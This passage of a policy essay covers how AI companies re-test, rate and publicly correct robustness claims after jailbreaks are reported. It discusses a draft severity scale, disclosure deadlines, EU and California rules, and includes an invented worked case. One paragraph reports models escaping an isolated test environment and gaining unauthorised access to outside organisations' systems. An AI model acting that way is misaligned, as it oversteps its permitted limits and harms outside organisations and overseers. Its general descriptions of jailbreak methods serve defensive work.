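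Narisetty and colleagues ran a small test of Progent three times, using only one processor and a hand-written attack. The result is still useful because they stated its limits. Nasr and colleagues advise academics to spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand, since its inventors are often best placed to see its weaknesses.

A team can also save money by running the cheapest tuned attack first and stopping if it works, because one clear break shows that the defence is not robust. Only defences that survive this attack need a long search or paid attackers.

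Groups can also share the cost of human testing. NIST describes a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents running on 13 leading models, and succeeded at least once against every model. An academic group could not organise this alone, but it could enter its defence in a similar event that accepted outside entries. If it released its code and a simple way to query the defence, others could test it at their own expense, although the group can't rely on anyone doing so. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that only one paper re-tested existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

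A small group still can't collect as much evidence as a large company. A limited budget justifies making a narrower claim, but not a broad claim based on a static test. Reviewers would have to accept papers whose defences partly fail. Tramèr and colleagues similarly wrote that some versions of the techniques behind the thirteen image defences they weakened might still improve robustness.

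## Who should update a claim about a deployed model, and when?

The company that runs a model should update its claims about that model. It should post a first notice as soon as it has reproduced an attack that contradicts a claim, and a full correction once it has repaired and re-tested the system. Outsiders can supply the evidence, but they can't edit the page where customers read the claim, and they often can't tell whether the company has since changed the system. Companies have usually started the repair without posting a notice first, which leaves customers reading the old claim in the meantime.

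### From a report to a revised claim

A workable procedure has seven steps:

1. Receive the report. The company publishes an address for reports and asks for the model version, date, settings, number of attempts and complete outputs.
2. Reproduce the attack. Staff run it on the same version, using the test requests behind the claim, and check the outputs by hand.
3. Rate how serious it is. The rating decides how fast the company has to act.
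4. Tell those affected. They include firms that build on the model, other developers whose models may share the weakness and, in serious cases, the government.
5. Repair the system, or restrict access to it until a repair is ready.
6. Re-test it with the reported attack, older attacks, new attacks tuned to the repaired system, and harmless requests.
7. Publish a dated change next to the original claim, with the old figure, the new one and the reason.

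An attack's severity rating should not decide whether the claim changes. A successful attack can refute the claim even if it causes no harm, and some dangerous attacks fall outside the threat model the claim covers.

If a company's staff can't reproduce an attack, they should tell the person who reported it what they tried. The company may have changed the system since the report, so it should keep recent versions available for testing.

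Step 6 is easy to do badly. When Anthropic repaired Fable 5's filters in June 2026, it published a figure for the technique Amazon had reported but none for new attacks. For step 7, a robustness claim could have a version history like the one Anthropic keeps for its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2026) lists each version of the policy with the date it took effect and a marked-up copy showing what changed.

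### Re-testing without a report

A robustness figure can go out of date without anybody reporting an attack.

| What changed | What to re-test |
|---|---|
| New model version | Everything, because the old figure describes another system |
| Stricter filter | Harmless requests, and attacks tuned to the new filter |
| Looser filter | Attacks, especially on topics the filter now allows |
| New tools, or more computing time per answer | Attacks that make use of them |
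| Stronger public attack, or a stronger model to write attacks | That attack or attacker, adapted to the current system |
| Incident at another company | The same weakness in the company's own system |
| Nothing for six months | Tuned attacks, using the best current attackers |

The row on stronger attackers may be the easiest to overlook because the company hasn't changed anything. In the Google DeepMind tests described earlier, Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance fell by more than half when a newer model wrote the attacks.

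An incident at one company can also lead another to find problems with its own models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own test records, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. These were failures of containment, not jailbreaks, but searching one's own records after another company's disclosure would also help with jailbreaks that work on several companies' models.

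Companies adjust filters often, and tuned attacks are too slow to repeat after every adjustment. A company could run a fixed set of attacks after each small change and save the tuned ones for larger changes or for when the fixed set's results change. This would sometimes miss a new weakness, so the company still needs the six-monthly test.

It also helps to state in advance what would trigger an update. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice for companies whose AI models could cause large-scale harm. When a company following the code explains to regulators why a model's risks are acceptable, it must also list foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. A public robustness claim could include a similar line, such as "we will re-test if anyone breaks a filter of this type".

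### A draft scale for severity

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations Anthropic's strongest models for defensive security work. A reviewer scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to get a level. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

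| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, already give the same help | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many kinds of target or attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
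| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public or very easy to find |

If the capability gain is zero, the reviewer rates the jailbreak CJS-0 and stops. Otherwise, the reviewer cannot lower the calculated level but can raise it, for instance when no repair is in sight or when a narrow technique has exposed one very dangerous flaw in common software. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of a database attack, taken from common tutorials, rates CJS-0.

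On the draft scale, universality is a matter of degree, measured by a breadth axis that counts the distinct offensive tasks a technique works on. This axis replaces the three categories in Anthropic's June post on Fable 5's return. In that post, a minor jailbreak gets past the filter only for requests that the company blocks as a precaution, a narrow harmful one obtains some specific harmful behaviour, and a universal one unlocks "an entire class of harmful behaviors". Neither document gives the number of tasks at which a jailbreak becomes universal. Anthropic's earlier bounties required answers to every target question, so a company that reports "no universal jailbreak" still needs to state its own threshold.

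Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021 and affected widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

This makes sense for deciding what to repair first, since an attacker gains little from help that is freely available elsewhere. It also means that a rating can fall without any repair, so every rating needs a date. The attack success rate behind the rating does not fall with it, and a claim that the attack refuted still needs to be corrected.

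The moving baseline also creates a problem when weak safeguards let two companies' models give the same dangerous help, because each company can point to the other's model and report no capability gain. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most powerful AI models, excludes information from its definition of catastrophic risk only if the public can get something substantially similar from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. Under that rule, a company could not excuse its model's answers by showing that a competitor's model gives them too. California's baseline seems better for judging whether the industry as a whole is making an attack easier, while Anthropic's seems better for deciding which of many reports a company should deal with today.

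On the discoverability axis, a jailbreak scores lower while its finder keeps it secret and higher once it is public, so publishing it raises its severity rating. The increase accurately reflects the risk, but a company could use it to press a tester to stay silent. A company should therefore also rate a jailbreak again if the method leaks.

### Companies that rate their own flaws

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says the proposal is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. A shared scale would let a company and a government discuss the same finding in the same terms. But a company doing the scoring would still have a conflict of interest, because a high rating can lead to urgent work, bad publicity or government action. The rule against lowering a calculated level gives limited protection, because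 the company chooses the four scores used to calculate it.

Companies have information that outsiders lack, such as records of whether anyone has used a technique. Testers also have a stake in the rating, since a higher one can mean a larger prize or more attention. As a reasonable compromise, the company could publish its score on each axis with its reasons and let the tester who reported the jailbreak attach an objection. For the two highest levels, a body such as UK AISI could rate the jailbreak separately.

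A rating scale would have settled only part of the dispute over Fable 5. Amazon's own examples would have scored near zero for capability gain, but reviewers could not have scored what the technique might obtain from harder code without testing it on such code. Reviewers who give a low rating should therefore say which tasks they tried.

### Lessons from software flaws

Software companies have handled reports like these for decades through coordinated disclosure. A researcher tells the company about a flaw privately, the company gets a limited time to repair it, and the researcher then publishes. The deadline gives the company a reason to act, and waiting to publish protects users in the meantime.

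Jailbreaks fit this pattern imperfectly. A programmer can often correct a software flaw by changing the faulty lines, but a company that retrains a filter can't be sure it has blocked slightly different versions of the attack. Anthropic acknowledges that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. One jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, so reporting it to only one can leave the others exposed.

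*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) adapts the software approach to AI. It proposes standard forms for reporting flaws and rules of conduct for testers. It calls for AI companies to run disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws and to promise not to take action against researchers who follow the rules. It also calls for a shared system that passes reports to every affected company. Anthropic's programme is narrower. It invites researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for collecting such reports.

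Legal protection matters because testing a safeguard can look like attacking it. A tester may break the terms of service just by sending the requests, and the company's automatic systems may close the account. UK AISI used accounts exempt from bans for its automated attack, but most researchers don't have such accounts.

The European Commission's code deals with both problems for some testers. Companies that sign it agree to give enough independent outside evaluators free access to their most capable models and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. They don't have to do this if the model counts as at least as safe as one already assessed. Access to the versions with the fewest safeguards would let evaluators measure how much a safeguard adds. The companies also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" for testing or publishing, which should rule out punitive account bans as well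 as lawsuits.

In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's published disclosure procedure. Companies may not train models on the evaluators' prompts without permission, which also keeps those prompts useful for a re-test.

The code ties this promise to evaluators whom companies select under published criteria. It is less clear whether the promise protects someone who finds a jailbreak independently. California's SB 53 gives outside testers even less protection. Its whistleblower rules cover employees who assess or manage serious risks, and legislators removed contractors from those rules before the bill passed, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

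### What to publish, and how soon

To understand a revised claim, customers need to know the model version, the type of attack, the attack budget, the success rate and whether the company has repaired the weakness, but they don't need the working prompts. The company can share those with other testers, who do need them, under an agreement that leaves the testers free to publish their conclusions.

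The case for withholding details is strong until a repair is ready and weaker afterwards, when secrecy mainly prevents others from checking the work. Open-weight models are harder, because nobody can repair the copies people have downloaded. Delaying publication gives users of these models time to add their own filters, but publication won't become safe however long it is delayed.

Permanently confidential evidence causes a different problem. The public has had to judge Amazon's report on Fable 5, for example, from other people's summaries. Companies could apply a rule from SB 53 more widely. Under that rule, a developer that redacts a document the law requires must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

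Contracts can also stop people from passing on warnings. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports that Anthropic loosened its confidentiality terms so that partners could tell others about software flaws its Mythos model had found. JPMorganChase, for example, could formally warn smaller banks for the first time. Those flaws were in other software, but the same argument for sharing warnings applies when a partner finds a jailbreak in a model many firms use.

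Deadlines vary widely. Software researchers often allow 90 days. Under the European Commission's code, a company cannot delay an evaluator's publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because disclosure would materially increase the risk. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that criminals are using to devastate power grids. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, but did not commit to correcting its public claims.

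A single deadline for the notice, the repair and the full correction would probably work badly. If it is short, the company will skip the tuned re-test, and if it is long, customers will rely on a figure the company knows is wrong. The notice takes little work, so it could be due within five business days of reproducing the attack. The deadline for the repair could depend on severity, and the full correction could follow when the re-test is finished.

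### What European and Californian rules require

The European code helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that do not follow the code must show by other adequate means that they comply. The obligations began in August 2025. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission could start enforcing them.

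Before releasing a model, a company that follows the code sends the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, a Model Report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The code's examples include serious incidents, changes in what the model can do, and developments that materially weaken the validity of earlier tests. A stronger public attack could be such a development. For its most capable models, the company must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

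Each update needs a version number, a date and an account of what changed and why. The company must give the update to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it, but those days start only once the update is finished, and the company has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish it. The public may not see the update, because the code only requires companies to publish summaries of these reports, and only as necessary.

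The code sets much shorter deadlines for serious incidents, ranging from two days for a severe disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. These apply when a model's involvement has led to such harm, so a jailbreak that a researcher demonstrates safely would not normally trigger these deadlines.

California's law imposes no general duty to update a claim after a successful attack. It requires a report when a developer releases a new frontier model (one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. These developers decide what counts as a substantial modification, but must publish how they decide.

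The law's ban on misleading statements is more relevant to old claims. It prohibits developers from materially misleading people about the catastrophic risks their frontier models pose, or about what they are doing to control those risks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time. A company that published a low attack success rate after honest testing would probably be exempt if someone later found a better attack. The exemption would be much harder to use if the company repeated the figure after reproducing that attack. The law does not settle whether leaving the old figure on a website counts as repeating it.

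Many robustness claims also fall outside the ban. Catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. The list includes expert-level help with biological weapons, but it includes cyber attacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A claim about blocking help for human hackers might not count. A model trained with less computing power is also exempt, however capable it is.

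Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only from developers above the revenue threshold. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

### The FTC inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies since the summer of 2026. In October, a spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for information about possible violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On 26 October, the FTC also demanded that Anthropic executives testify (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

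The inquiry appears to centre on safety incidents, privacy and safeguards, with no public sign that it concerns a particular robustness figure. It could still involve robustness claims. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) relays one unnamed source's account that the agency also asked for marketing materials. If so, investigators could compare what the companies told customers with what they knew from their own tests.

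A subpoena is a demand for evidence, and the FTC has not announced a finding that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the law. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the agency (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

### One invented report

Suppose a company sells a coding assistant with a filter against harmful cyber requests. On 1 March it reported that text-only attacks on version 4.0 succeeded on 6 of 200 harmful requests (3%) within 100 queries each. On Monday 4 May a researcher writes that a new method, which spreads a request over several messages, worked on 14 of 20 requests within 40 queries.

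By Wednesday, staff have run the method on the original 200 requests. The automated judge flags 70 successes and human reviewers confirm 58 of them, a rate of 29%. Plain requests with the same number of attempts succeed twice, so the method accounts for nearly all of the difference. The researcher's 70% and the company's 29% can both be right, since the researcher chose a different, much smaller set of requests. Either rate refutes the 3% claim, because the attack is within the threat model. That day, the company posts a notice beside the claim without describing the method.

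The severity rating is less clear. Security experts find that weaker public models could have given 49 of the 58 answers, so the company proposes a low score for capability gain. The researcher objects that the other nine would help a professional attacker. Those nine should carry more weight, because an attacker would use the most valuable answers. The company raises the score and records both opinions. It then warns the firms that build on its model and two competitors whose models turn out to have the same weakness.

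On 18 May the company releases version 4.1 with a retrained filter, but gives no new figure yet. The re-test takes two more weeks:

| Test of version 4.1 | Result |
|---|---|
| Reported method, replayed | 1 of 200 (0.5%) |
| Attacks from the March test | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| New attacks tuned to version 4.1 | 22 of 200 (11%) |
| Best result for each request | 26 of 200 (13%) |
| Harmless requests blocked | 48 of 2,000 (2.4%), up from 30 (1.5%) |

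The company could truthfully announce that it now blocks the reported method 99.5% of the time, but customers would learn little about how version 4.1 copes with other attacks. The change it publishes beside the original claim reads:

> 1 June: On 1 March we reported that attacks succeeded on 3% of 200 harmful requests against version 4.0. That figure was too low. A method reported to us on 4 May succeeded on 29% of the same requests. Version 4.1 blocks this method on all but one request, but at least one attack still succeeds within 100 queries on 13% of requests. Version 4.1 also blocks 2.4% of harmless requests, up from 1.5%. The researcher who found the method may publish it from 15 June.

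The last date is 30 business days after the report, the longest delay the European code normally allows. If the company had cited the 3% figure to the AI Office to justify releasing the model, it would also have to update its Model Report. The severity rating may fall later in the year if other public models start giving the nine valuable answers, but the page should still show the 29% figure for version 4.0.
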